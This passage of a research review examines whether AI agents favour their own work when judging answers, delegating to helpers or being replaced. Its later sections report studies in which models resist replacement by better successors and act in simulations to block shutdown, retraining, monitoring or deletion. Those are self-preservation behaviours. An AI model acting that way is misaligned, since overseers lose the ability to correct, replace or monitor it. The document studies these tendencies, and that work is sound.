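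An agent's stated confidence may partly reflect its attachment. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the confidence models report depends more on their commitment to an answer than on whether it is right. A researcher who takes such reports at face value will count some of the agent's attachment as misjudgment, and so overestimate b and underestimate k.

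### When the agent knows more than the researcher

Even accurate success rates can mislead, because they are averages and the agent may know more about a particular task. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of its tasks and a helper at 70%. The agent can recognize the half of its tasks that it handles well. It succeeds at 90% of those and 30% of the others, while the helper succeeds at 70% of both kinds. If the agent keeps the tasks it handles well and hands over the rest, 80% of all the tasks succeed, compared with 70% if it hands over everything. But a researcher who knew only the averages could mistake this choice for attachment to its own part, because the agent kept half the work despite having a lower average success rate than the helper.

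The researcher can check whether the agent was right to trust itself by having the helper attempt the tasks the agent kept. If the agent did better on them, its self-trust was justified.

Researchers disagree about how much private knowledge language models have of their own abilities. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, recorded the internal activity of three small models as they read questions, and trained simple classifiers to predict from it whether a given model would answer correctly. Classifiers that used the model's own activity did little or no better than classifiers that used another model's. But the models were usually right or wrong about the same questions, so activity that predicted one model's success also predicted the others'. On questions that only one of two models got right, using the model's own activity made predictions about 5% better for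 factual questions and no better for mathematics. This may be because a model's activity carries some trace of whether it remembers a fact, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem can be detected from the activity of any model that reads it.

Other results suggest that models have little private knowledge about themselves. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B learned to predict whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct more accurately than Llama3-70B did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that when two small models trained on the same data about the behavior of one of them, that model predicted itself no better than the other did. Private knowledge can therefore justify a little self-trust on factual questions, but it is a weak reason for an agent to do most of the work itself when a much better helper is available. An agent halfway through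 a task knows more about it than a newcomer, but researchers can remove that advantage by giving the helper the full record of the work so far.

### Models that prefer their own answers

Developers often use language models to grade answers, and researchers have studied self-trust most closely in this setting. Many studies have found that a model tends to rate its own answers above those of other models. This may be because the model is attached to its answers or because its answers are better.

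Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated these explanations by using mathematics, factual and programming questions with answers that they could check. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The judges did not know who had written which answer, and they saw each pair in both orders. Chen and colleagues then took the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and calculated two figures for each judge:

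- **Legitimate self-preference:** of the times the judge preferred its own answer, how often that answer was the correct one.
- **Harmful self-preference:** of the times its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, how often the judge still preferred its own.

On the mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate self-preference of 96.57% and a harmful self-preference of 86%. Both figures can be high because the model was seldom the one that was wrong. Suppose it is right in 960 of 1,000 such pairs and prefers its own answer in all of them. If it also prefers its own answer in 34 of the other 40, its preference is legitimate about 97% of the time, but it still prefers its own answer in 85% of the pairs where it is wrong. An agent like this would be right to keep most tasks, but it would also keep most of the tasks it should hand over.

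A model can show harmful self-preference without being attached to its own answer. If it makes an algebra mistake, it may repeat the mistake when it checks the answer, and so sincerely believe the wrong answer is right. The same misunderstanding could also lead it to accept another model's wrong answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement over the correct answer as often as it had chosen its own, it was judging badly and had no preference for its own work. Only the difference between the two rates could count as self-preference.

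In mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 54% of its vote when comparing them with correct ones. It gave other models' wrong answers 34%, so poor judging doesn't explain the remaining 20 points. Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers 31% and other models' wrong answers 36%, so it showed no self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies in this way, using 37,448 comparisons. They attribute 89.6% of the self-preference those studies would have measured to poor judging, leaving 10.4% unexplained.

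The remainder was larger in some of the strongest models, but the figure for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics rests on only 20 questions. Some of the remainder may also have a cause other than attachment. A judge may find its own wrong answer convincing because the steps match how it would reason, not because the answer is its own. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacements that reached the same wrong answer. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two models can reach the same answer by different steps.

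The two studies also had different results for step-by-step reasoning as a remedy. Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when models reasoned this way before judging. Roytburg and colleagues, who used the replacement answers as a control, found no consistent benefit, and self-preference rose in some Qwen models. Reasoning may make a model a better judge in general without changing how it treats its own work.

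A more direct approach is to keep the work the same and change only who appears to have produced it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a list of 200. The models then scored one another's selections. Since the models wrote no text, a judge couldn't recognize its own style. Without labels, the judges showed no overall preference for their own selections after the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

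Chae and colleagues then told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model," whether or not this was true. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as the judge's own. All ten models favored work labeled as their own, but in different ways. Compared with unlabeled scores, Claude Opus 4.7 raised the scores of work labeled as its own, GPT-5.5 lowered the scores of work labeled as another model's, and most of the others did both. In a second experiment with research proposals, models rated proposals labeled as their own more novel and exciting but slightly less feasible.

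A belief about quality could still explain the label's effect, even though actual differences in quality can't. A strong model might reasonably expect its work to be better than that of an unnamed language model, and rely on that expectation when a selection is hard to judge. Researchers could test this by telling the judge that the other model's selections had the same average score as its own. If the label still mattered, attachment would be a more likely explanation.

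### Showing or hiding a first answer

An agent may also be attached to something it has already said. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, using two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. After a model answered, the researchers either told it another language model's supposed answer and accuracy or gave it no advice. The model then gave a final answer. In half of the trials it could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx."

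The model studied most closely, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice contradicted its first answer, it changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less when their first answers were visible.

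This comparison removes most of the other terms in the switch-point formula. The model has the same knowledge, question and advice in both conditions, and it faces no penalty for changing its answer. Seeing its first answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, though it shouldn't have, because the answer came from knowledge the model still has. Researchers can't run this experiment on people, because people remember their first answers.

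Kumaran and colleagues tested three other explanations:

- The model might have been copying the visible answer without thinking. In an easy task about even numbers, they replaced its first answer with a wrong one, and it changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer.
- Text in the prompt might outweigh knowledge from training. They invented cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, and the effect remained.
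- Any visible answer might have had the same effect. When they told the model that the answer came from a different language model, it changed its mind about as often as when the answer was hidden (33.2% and 31.3%).

The last result is the best evidence that the model favored the answer because it was its own. But the model may only have been staying consistent, since language models learn from text in which speakers rarely contradict themselves without a reason. Sticking to an answer doesn't show concern for having a part in the result, and the same model might have handed over the whole task without hesitation.

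The same experiment also found the opposite bias. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted it. A model that follows the laws of probability should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than it is. Gemma switched much sooner:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which it should switch | Confidence below which it usually switched |
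|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually gave in to an adviser that was right half the time on two-answer questions, which is no better than chance, unless Gemma was at least 77% sure of its own answer. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, contradictory advice reduced Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times as much as it should have, while advice that agreed with Gemma raised its confidence by about the right amount. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may teach models to defer to other people's opinions. They add that sycophancy alone should have made the model overreact to agreement too.

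Trusting a helper too much makes b negative in the switch-point formula, which can hide attachment. When Gemma could see its first answer and the advice contradicted it, the two biases largely canceled out, and its final confidence was only about 9 points too high on average. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was 30 points too low. A researcher who tested only the visible condition would have thought Gemma was fairly reasonable and missed both biases.

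### Why competent agents should defer less

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) shows that how much an agent should defer to a helper depends on the helper's accuracy, how good the agent is at the task, and what the agent does with a wrong suggestion. This is true even if the agent has no attachment to its own part.

Let G be the agent's accuracy without help, H its accuracy after a correct suggestion, and L its accuracy after a wrong one. If the source is right with probability r, the agent's accuracy with help is rH + (1 − r)L. As long as correct suggestions help more than wrong ones, asking for help is worthwhile when

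r > (G − L) / (H − L)

A weak agent that is right 10% of the time alone, 80% after a correct suggestion and 5% after a wrong one should consult any source that is right more than 7% of the time. For a strong agent with figures of 90%, 95% and 30%, the threshold is 92%. A source that is right 80% of the time would raise the weak agent's accuracy from 10% to 65% and lower the strong agent's from 90% to 82%. An agent that hands over the task completely accepts whatever the helper produces, so H is 1, L is 0, and the rule becomes r > G, which is the switch-point formula with no costs, misjudgment or attachment.

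Kawada and Kellis measured these quantities for nine models on arithmetic problems. They gave the models wrong suggestions that were close to the right answer. On problems that a model could almost never solve alone, such suggestions raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because they showed roughly where the answer lay. On problems that models usually solved, they lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4%. For every model, the reliability a source needed for consulting it to help rose from about zero on the hardest problems to at least 95% on easier ones. So no rule based only on the source's reliability could be best for any of them. With a source that was right 80% of the time, always consulting it was better than never consulting it, but some models' accuracy was up to 9.5 percentage points lower than if they had consulted it only when it helped.

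A strong model that refuses advice may therefore look attached to its own part when it is protecting its accuracy. Advice can lower its accuracy partly because it trusts advice too much. An ideal reasoner could ignore bad advice, so hearing it would never make its answers worse. The models gave their own prior judgment only 20% to 65% of the weight it deserved, which fits Gemma's overreaction to contradiction. Researchers who compare how often models defer should match them on how well they do the task alone, or the most capable models will seem the most attached.

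An agent's trust in a helper also depends on the kind of mistakes the helper makes. Gemma-4-31B accepted 6% of ordinary wrong suggestions, but 65% of those that matched its own most common mistake. So an agent is likely to overrate a helper that shares its weaknesses, such as another copy of the same model, and a test that used only such helpers could miss the agent's attachment to its own part.

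Kawada and Kellis also found that a model's stated judgment of a suggestion may have little to do with how it uses the suggestion. After correctly rejecting a proposed solution to a logic puzzle when asked to check it, models adopted the same solution 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as a suggestion. An agent's stated opinion of a helper may be just as poor a guide to the belief behind the agent's choice.

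Researchers could show an agent the success rates of two unnamed candidates for a task, without revealing that one of them is the agent itself. The task is initially assigned to that candidate, and the agent decides how much better the other must be before it reassigns the task. The researchers then reveal which record is the agent's own and repeat the choice. If the agent now requires a larger advantage, the cause would be either attachment or a belief that the record understates its abilities. Raising the stakes would help to distinguish between the two.

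## Whether AI agents hand tasks to more capable helpers

A model that changes its answer after hearing advice still gives the final answer itself. In a handoff test, it can let a helper do the task instead. The researcher follows four steps:

1. Measure how often the agent succeeds alone, using tasks with checkable answers.
2. Offer it a helper, stating how often the helper succeeds and what it costs.
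3. Record which tasks the agent hands over.
4. Compare the results with those that other choices would have produced.

Counting handoffs is not enough to tell whether an agent cares about outcomes or about its own contribution. For example, an agent might solve 60 of 100 tasks alone, while a free helper would solve 80, including 30 of the 40 that the agent would fail.

| What the agent hands over | Tasks solved |
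|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| 40 tasks at random | about 68 |
| All 100 tasks | 80 |
| The 40 tasks it would fail | 90 |

An agent that hands over 40 tasks may be using the helper very well or rather badly. If it can't tell which tasks it will fail, it should hand over every task.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, ran a test of this kind with 17 models and difficult science and factual questions. Each model saw how a teammate had done on earlier questions. It then answered each new question or passed it to the teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's correct answers. Nearly all the models passed on more questions when the teammate was more accurate. Many also tended to pass on questions they had gotten wrong alone, but the link was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.3 after accounting for visible signs of difficulty. Some models strongly tended to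 answer questions themselves, even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly. Ackerman suggests that the later stages of training may have given these models traits that discourage delegation.

### A sentence of confidence or doubt

An agent's decision to hand over a task depends partly on how likely it thinks it is to succeed. *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026) studied this in models that write out their reasoning before they act. Each model first answered a set of problems without help, to show which ones it could solve. It then got the same problems again and could either answer or call a tool.

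The researchers cut off this second round of reasoning just before its end, added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer," and let the model continue. Everything before the added sentence was identical, so that sentence must have caused any difference in what the model did next.

They tested nine small and medium-sized models on two sets of about 1,000 questions, StrategyQA and MuSiQue. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that call for outside facts, such as whether Gandhi watched the television show *Bonanza*, and the tool was a web search. In MuSiQue, the prompt already contained the passages needed to answer, and the tool picked out the most relevant ones.

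Models called the tool a median of 20.6 percentage points more often after the doubtful sentence than after the confident one. One of Google's Gemma models called it on 13% of the MuSiQue problems after the confident sentence and 80% after the doubtful one. Two larger models, from DeepSeek and MiniMax, showed differences of 53 to 70 points.

But the sentences mostly didn't change the right decisions. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a change as well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a problem it had failed alone, or switched to answering a problem it had solved alone. A median of 42% of changes met this standard, and the median advantage over changing the same number of decisions at random was only 2 points.

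If these models had been strongly attached to answering problems themselves, one added sentence should not have made them hand off so many. But the sentence may not have changed what they believed about their chances of success. In ordinary text, a writer who admits to doubt often then looks something up, and the models may have continued that pattern. That would explain why they responded so strongly to the sentence and so little to whether they needed help. They did have some sense of when they needed it, since without any added sentence they called the tool more often on problems they had failed than on those they had solved in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, though the median difference was only 5.6 points.

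### A free expert who is always right

Saxena and Upadhyay also replaced the tool with an expert that the models could consult without penalty and that, according to the prompt, returned a correct worked answer. An agent that cares only about the result can't lose by asking such an expert. Yet the nine models answered alone on 19% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model and the question set. They had failed 11% to 45% of these problems when working without help. Qwen3-14B kept 92% of the MuSiQue problems and had failed about a third of those. So on roughly 31% of all the MuSiQue problems, it turned down a promised correct answer even though its own earlier answer had been wrong.

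Attachment could produce this result, but so could overconfidence. The models had usually worked out an answer before they chose, and the expert would have seemed useful only to a model that doubted its answer. Some of these answers were probably right, since a model that fails a problem once may solve it on a second attempt.

The instructions are another possible cause. The prompt told the model to solve the problem step by step and let it decide whether to use the tool. A model that followed the first instruction closely would answer without the tool whenever it could.

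The difference between the two question sets also counts against attachment. Models kept 64% to 96% of the MuSiQue problems, but all except one kept 19% to 44% of the StrategyQA problems. An agent that wants a part in a success should keep more of the tasks it usually gets right. These models kept more of the MuSiQue problems, even though their median accuracy without help was 63% on MuSiQue and 76% on StrategyQA. They may have kept the MuSiQue problems because they had the passages and nothing seemed to be missing.

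On StrategyQA, eight of the nine models called the expert less often than they had called the web search, although the expert was guaranteed to be right. This detail fits attachment better, because a model still has to work out the answer after a search, while the expert supplies it. But on MuSiQue, seven of the nine called the expert slightly more often than the original tool. A habit of searching when a fact is missing would also explain the StrategyQA result, even if the models had no wish to answer the questions themselves.

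### Eleven models that could call one another

Agents outside such experiments rarely have a perfect expert available, and they often have to decide whether to get help in the middle of a long task. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models from seven companies a tool for passing any part of a task to one of the others. The helper received only the instructions the agent wrote for it. The tasks came from the existing benchmarks GAIA (general questions that require tools), BFCL (sequences of software commands) and τ-bench (customer-service conversations).

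In the first condition, the models knew only one another's names. They delegated less than once every two tasks on GAIA and almost never on τ-bench:

| Benchmark | Delegations per task | Actual score | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0.41 | 41% | 68% |
| BFCL | 0.17 | 54% | 85% |
| τ-bench | 0.02 | 70% | 85% |

To estimate the ceiling, Gao and colleagues identified the main skill each task required and found the model that had performed best on that skill in a separate set of tasks. They assumed that the agent handed the whole task to this model and that the model succeeded at its usual rate. The resulting scores were 15 to 31 points above the actual scores.

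This gap measures what better delegation might have achieved, but the agents did not knowingly give up that much, because they had no records showing which helper was best. The estimate may also be too high. The separate set had only 32 GAIA tasks, so the top score among 11 models was probably partly luck. On τ-bench, a helper that could not see the conversation with the customer would have had trouble taking it over. But agents could in principle exceed the ceiling by choosing a different helper for each step.

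In other conditions, the models could look up each peer's past performance. When they had to request this information, the share of handoffs that went to the best available peer rose from 14% to 30%, but average scores hardly changed, partly because there were so few handoffs. On GAIA, the models delegated only 0.19 times per task, even less than before.

That drop doesn't necessarily show that agents hold on to their work even when they know who could do it better, because these agents also received new instructions. One told them not to delegate when the gain was smaller than the cost. Another said "do not delegate work the user explicitly asked you to perform," which an agent could reasonably apply to the entire task. In every condition, the prompt also said that cost mattered and that fewer tool calls were better when the results were equivalent. Low delegation rates in this study may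 therefore show that the agents were following instructions.

### Helpers from the same company

When they delegated, some models favored helpers made by the same company. GPT-5.5 had ten possible helpers, and only one, its sibling GPT-5.4, also came from OpenAI. If GPT-5.5 had chosen at random, it would have sent about 5 of its 52 handoffs to GPT-5.4. It sent 19, or 3.65 times as many. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose its sibling 1.85 times as often as chance would predict, but it made only 27 handoffs. Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 594 handoffs each, and chose their siblings 1.48 and 1.53 times as often as chance would predict. Anthropic's models showed no preference, and Gemini-3.1-Pro chose its sibling less often than chance would predict (0.70 times).

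Chance is a poor standard because it treats all helpers as equally good. Gemini-3-Flash's only sibling was Gemini-3.1-Pro, which scored 93% on GAIA without information about its peers, so it was a reasonable choice. Pro's only sibling was the weaker Flash, which would be a good reason for Pro to choose other models. Models from other companies also sent a disproportionate share of their handoffs to Google's and Anthropic's models. GPT-5.5's preference for the less advanced GPT-5.4 is harder to explain by helper quality, but 19 handoffs could come from a handful of similar tasks. A fairer standard would be how often other companies' models chose GPT-5.4 for the same kind of work.

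Even a real preference for delegating to other models from its own company would not show that an agent wants to do the work itself, because these figures cover only work it gave away. The preference would suggest concern for its own contribution only if the agent regarded those models as itself.

### Not knowing when to ask for help

An agent with no attachment may still keep tasks it should hand over because it doesn't realize it is failing. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, worked out when an agent should pass a task to a stronger model partway through. For an agent that is about to answer, the rule is the switch-point formula without misjudgment or attachment. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time, and a handoff is 15% as bad as a wrong answer, the agent should hand over any task on which it has less than a 75% chance of being right. Earlier in the task, it should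 also consider the effort the remaining work would take, which favors handing over at once, and the chance of learning more about how the work is going, which favors waiting.

Shaikh tested such a rule in a simulation, then made the agent unable to tell some of its failures from successes. When this applied to 30% of failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and handoffs fell from 47% of tasks to 37%. The agent's only objective was a good result at a low cost, yet it asked for help less often when it needed help just as much. To an observer, it would have looked reluctant to give up its work.

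In a test with real models, a small programming model could pass its work to a larger one. At the same cost, handing over partway through gave better results than waiting to check the finished answer. A separate rule, fitted to records of earlier attempts, decided when to hand over, so any attachment the small model had to doing the work itself could not have affected the decision. Researchers could use a rule like this as a baseline and measure how many more tasks a model keeps when it makes the decision itself.

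The software around a model can also change how often it delegates. In *MetaCogAgent*, Wang and Shu (2026) built a system of three GPT-4 agents with different specialties. Before each task, an agent rated its confidence, and the system combined this rating with the agent's past success on similar tasks. If the combined score was too low, the system looked for a better-suited agent. It reassigned 31% of the 700 tasks, including 10.5% of the easy ones and 41.5% of the hard ones. All three agents ran on the same model, so whether an agent kept a task depended on its instructions, its record and the system's rule.

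### Skill at delegating, and training

An agent may also keep a task because it is bad at explaining the task to others. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models organize a team of helpers. The main agent could not answer or use tools itself, so the test can't detect reluctance to delegate. However, the helpers' success depended greatly on which model instructed them. Across eight kinds of task, with the same pool of helpers, GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 points as the main agent and Qwen3-30b-a3b averaged 25.2.

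The switch-point formula should therefore use the helper's success rate when this particular agent instructs it. Suppose a helper solves 80% of tasks when it reads the user's own request, but only 55% when it reads the agent's summary. An agent that solves 60% alone is right to keep its tasks, even though a researcher who tested the helper on users' own requests would expect the agent to hand them over.

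Agents also get better results when they know what each helper does well. Gao and colleagues improved GPT-5.4's results by giving it lessons from earlier attempts. Leaving out the descriptions of how each helper had performed lowered scores by an average of 2.5 points across four kinds of task, compared with 1.2 points for leaving out general workflows and 1.8 points for leaving out practical tips.

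Developers have begun to train models to delegate. *SearchSwarm* (2026) describes a method for teaching a model when to delegate, how to define a subtask, what the helper needs to know and how to use the result. A model without such training might do everything itself just because it hasn't learned to delegate.

The rewards used in training can also make a model delegate too much. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes how the developers of Kimi, a Chinese model, rewarded it partly for running several helpers at once. A simple bonus for this can lead an agent to create helpers that do nothing useful, so the developers added another reward term and a measure of real progress. When an agent creates useless helpers, or keeps every task because training rewarded only answers it produced alone, its behavior reflects those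 rewards rather than humility or attachment to its own contribution.

Training could give an agent either a habit of answering or a real attachment to its work, so knowing that an agent keeps tasks because of its training doesn't show which one it has. Its behavior in an unfamiliar situation is more informative. If the agent has to stop and compare its own success rate with a helper's, a habit should weaken, but attachment should still affect its choice.

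### A test that varies only who acts

These explanations suggest a cleaner handoff test. Researchers would have the agent and a helper attempt each question 100 times in advance, which is easy with models. Before asking the agent a question, they would tell it both results for that question, for instance that it was right 60 times and the helper 70. Because the results are for that exact question rather than an average over many, the agent would have little reason to expect to do better than its record.

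As in Owens and colleagues' quiz, the agent and the helper would both answer every question, and the agent would decide beforehand whose answer counts. Choosing the helper's answer would then carry no penalty and save no effort. The helper would read the user's original request, so the agent's skill at giving instructions wouldn't matter. The experimenters would tell the agent in the prompt that the user wants a correct answer and doesn't mind who provides it.

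In a second condition, the same model would read the same records as an observer and decide whether to move a question between two other agents. Any reluctance to move it would have causes other than concern for the model's own contribution, such as a tendency to leave assignments as they are or to treat small differences as unimportant.

The wording should be the same in both conditions, including the names of the agents. If the prompt called the helper an "expert" only when the model itself was competing with it, the label alone could create a difference between the conditions. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested two copies of the same model that could defer to each other. When the copies had different status, one deferred in 24% of trials and the other in 59%. With equal status, the figures were 43% and 44%.

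The researchers would vary the helper's advantage and find how large it must be in each condition before the model reassigns questions. Suppose the model moves questions between two other agents when the second is at least 3 points better, but gives up its own questions only when the helper is at least 11 points better. The extra 8 points are the best estimate of the model's attachment to its own contribution, though they could include some distrust of its own record.

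A model trained to sound modest might instead give up its own questions more readily than it would take questions from another agent, and this modesty could hide some attachment to its own contribution. Reliably telling a handoff rate of 50% from one of 55% would take about 1,600 questions in each condition. The researchers should tell the agent that it will get more questions whatever it decides, because an agent that expects permanent replacement may have other reasons to resist.

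Another version of the test would assign each question to the helper first and let the agent claim it. An agent that just sticks with existing assignments would leave the question with the helper. An agent that wants a part in the result would sometimes claim the question even when the helper had the better record. It would do so more often than an observer, overseeing two other agents with the same two records, would move the question from the better agent to the worse one.

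## Whether AI systems accept a better replacement

An agent that hands over one question will soon get another, but an agent that loses its place to a successor gives up all its work. If the successor would do the work better, outcome concern favors the change. It does so more clearly than in a single handoff, because the cost of switching arises only once. If the successor will handle N tasks, the rule for switching becomes

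p_helper − p_self ≥ c/(N × V) + b + k

Suppose that switching to a successor does as much harm as 50 failed tasks, and that the successor will handle 10,000 tasks. The successor makes up for that harm if its success rate is half a percentage point higher than the current system's. An agent that insists on a much larger improvement is probably either misjudging the successor or attached to something other than outcomes.

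An agent that wanted to keep running would resist replacement even if it cared nothing for the task, because replacement usually also means that the agent stops running, and its developer may delete it. Researchers call such resistance *self-preservation*, and they have studied it much more than concern for one's own contribution.

### The same upgrade from both sides

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, had 23 models judge the same software upgrades twice. One version described the model as the system a company was using and might replace, and the other described it as the proposed successor. Both versions gave the two systems' scores on three to five standard tests, on which the successor scored up to 5 percentage points higher on average. The model then recommended keeping the old system or switching.

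Either answer can be reasonable, since switching may cost more than a small improvement is worth, but that cost is the same whichever system the model is playing. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of the 1,000 scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the old system when playing the old one, and switching when playing the new one.

The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason step by step, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%. Random answers would produce a rate of 25%, but they would equally often make a model recommend against itself in both roles. Most of the models for which Migliarini and colleagues give a full breakdown almost never did that. (The figures differ by a fraction of a point from the main results.)

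| Model | Switch in both roles | Keep in both roles | For itself in both roles | Against itself in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 22.8% | 0.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 41.4% | 2.9% | 54.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 63.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 23.7% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b recommended switching in 96% of scenarios when it was cast as the successor, but in only 42% when it was cast as the old system.

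Self-preservation was most common when the successor was less than 2 points better, which was the case in about half of the scenarios, and became rarer as the gap grew. Models in the old system's role often brought up drawbacks that the prompt had not mentioned, such as the risk of disruption, but dismissed the same drawbacks when they were in the successor's role. The students in Owens and colleagues' study also favored themselves mainly when the two estimates were close. A preference like this does little harm on any one task, but the harm would add up if a company kept the weaker system for years.

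Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the upgrades as neutral evaluators, playing neither the old system nor its successor. These evaluators also often kept the old system when the gap was small, so some caution about switching is reasonable. But gpt-oss-20b agreed with its own neutral verdict in about 81% of scenarios when it played the successor and in only 51% when it played the old system. All six models in this comparison agreed with their neutral verdicts less often when they played the old system. The disagreements therefore came mostly from models resisting replacement, and less from models overselling themselves as successors.

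### Successors from the same family

Three models were more likely to accept a successor when the prompt described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old system, meaning the same model with further training. The self-preservation rate fell from 77% to 68% in Qwen3-30B-Instruct, from 55% to 37% in gpt-oss-20b, and from 33% to 17% in Qwen3-30B-Thinking, although the last model's rate varied a lot between runs. When the prompt mentioned that a competing model was answering the same question, all three rates rose by about 5 percentage points.

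Migliarini and colleagues conclude that models resist a break in identity more than they resist change. But a fine-tuned version of the same model would probably also work with the company's existing software, which weakens the argument about switching costs. To separate the two explanations, researchers could describe an unrelated successor that needs no software changes.

In a more realistic version, each model kept its real name and saw published test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, even though Claude's results were better than its own. GPT-5.1 preferred GPT-5.2 to other companies' models. This resembles the preference some models showed for delegating to models from their own company. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether the same-company preference comes from what models learned about product families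 in training or from deliberate tuning. This version had no role reversal, and staying with one supplier can be sensible, so it is weaker evidence of bias than the main experiment.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preservation rate, but it also accepted nearly every challenger (51% to 100% of trials). These included GPT-5, which had scored 68.6% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with Claude's 83.4%. Migliarini and colleagues therefore warn that Claude's low rate may reflect indiscriminate deference. The breakdown above supports this, since Claude recommended against itself in both roles in almost a quarter of the scenarios. An agent concerned with outcomes would accept a better successor and reject a worse one, so a replacement test needs to include both.

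### Who bears the cost

Recommending an upgrade has no consequences for a model. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark in which agents could act on their decisions in a simulation, tested 15 models on 142 scenarios. In a typical scenario, a simulated human raised a problem, and the agent used its tools to check the facts and learned that solving the problem would get it shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained. The human then left the decision to the agent.

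Zhang and colleagues counted any behavior that prevented, delayed or reversed that step as self-preservation, whatever the agent's reason. They found it in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those cases the step never happened. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The overall rate is weak evidence of whether agents accept a better successor, because only one of the nine types of decision involved handing work to a replacement. The rate also includes milder behavior. For example, in 43% of the Claude Haiku 5.5 episodes counted as self-preservation, the model gave the decision back to the human, which may have been reasonable.

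Four comparisons in which the agent made the same decision but different parties bore the cost are more informative:

| The agent's task | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Label examples for training a monitor | The monitor will watch the agent: 21% | It will watch another agent or an employee: 7% |
| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's replacement and deletion: 24% | The score changes nothing: 5% |
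| Mark which services survive a budget cut | The agent fails to qualify: 51% | An ordinary tool fails to qualify: 64% |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds a clinic's only notes: 54% | It holds no such notes: 10% |

In the first two comparisons, resistance was 14 and 19 points higher when the agent itself would bear the consequences, so its own fate made some difference. But this doesn't show that the agent cared about its own contribution. An agent under a monitor keeps all its work, so a wish to contribute gives it no reason to object. The agent that does well on the knowledge test loses both its work and its existence, and could object to losing either.

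In the budget-cut test by Zhang and colleagues, agents resisted the cut 51% of the time when they would lose their own place and 64% of the time when an ordinary tool would be lost. The difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that agents care more about tools than about themselves. None of the agents that protected the tool cited their own fate. They may have worried about the people who used the service or been reluctant to cut anything, and either motive could also explain much of the resistance when the agent's own place was at stake. Without the tool comparison, the 51% rate would have looked like strong evidence of self-preservation.

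Resistance rose most, from 10% to 54%, when deleting the agent's memory would also destroy a free clinic's notes. The notes existed nowhere else, so even an agent that cared only about the clinic and its patients would have a good reason to resist. Zhang and colleagues counted only keeping or copying the memory as self-preservation, not warning the human, so the agents did more than they needed to. Even so, most of this resistance looks like concern for the outcome, and a researcher who saw only the 54% could easily have mistaken it for a wish to survive.

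### A better successor, or a reliable fallback

Zhang and colleagues also changed one condition at a time in 12 of the scenarios. In the original versions, nothing else was nearly as capable as the agent, the fallback had about a 30% chance of covering its work, and the agent faced permanent deletion. Agents resisted and prevented the required step in 24% of these episodes.

| Change to the scenario | Effect on blocked outcomes |
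|---|---|
| The agent faces restriction instead of deletion | −12 points |
| The work is covered without the agent | −8 points |
| A better successor is already licensed | −5 points (not significant) |

Agents that care about the outcome should resist less when the work will get done anyway, as happened in the second row. An agent that wanted to do the work itself would have no such reason to resist less, because a reliable fallback makes its own part unnecessary. Most of the decrease came from episodes in which agents cited the task as their reason for resisting, while the share in which they cited their own fate did not change.

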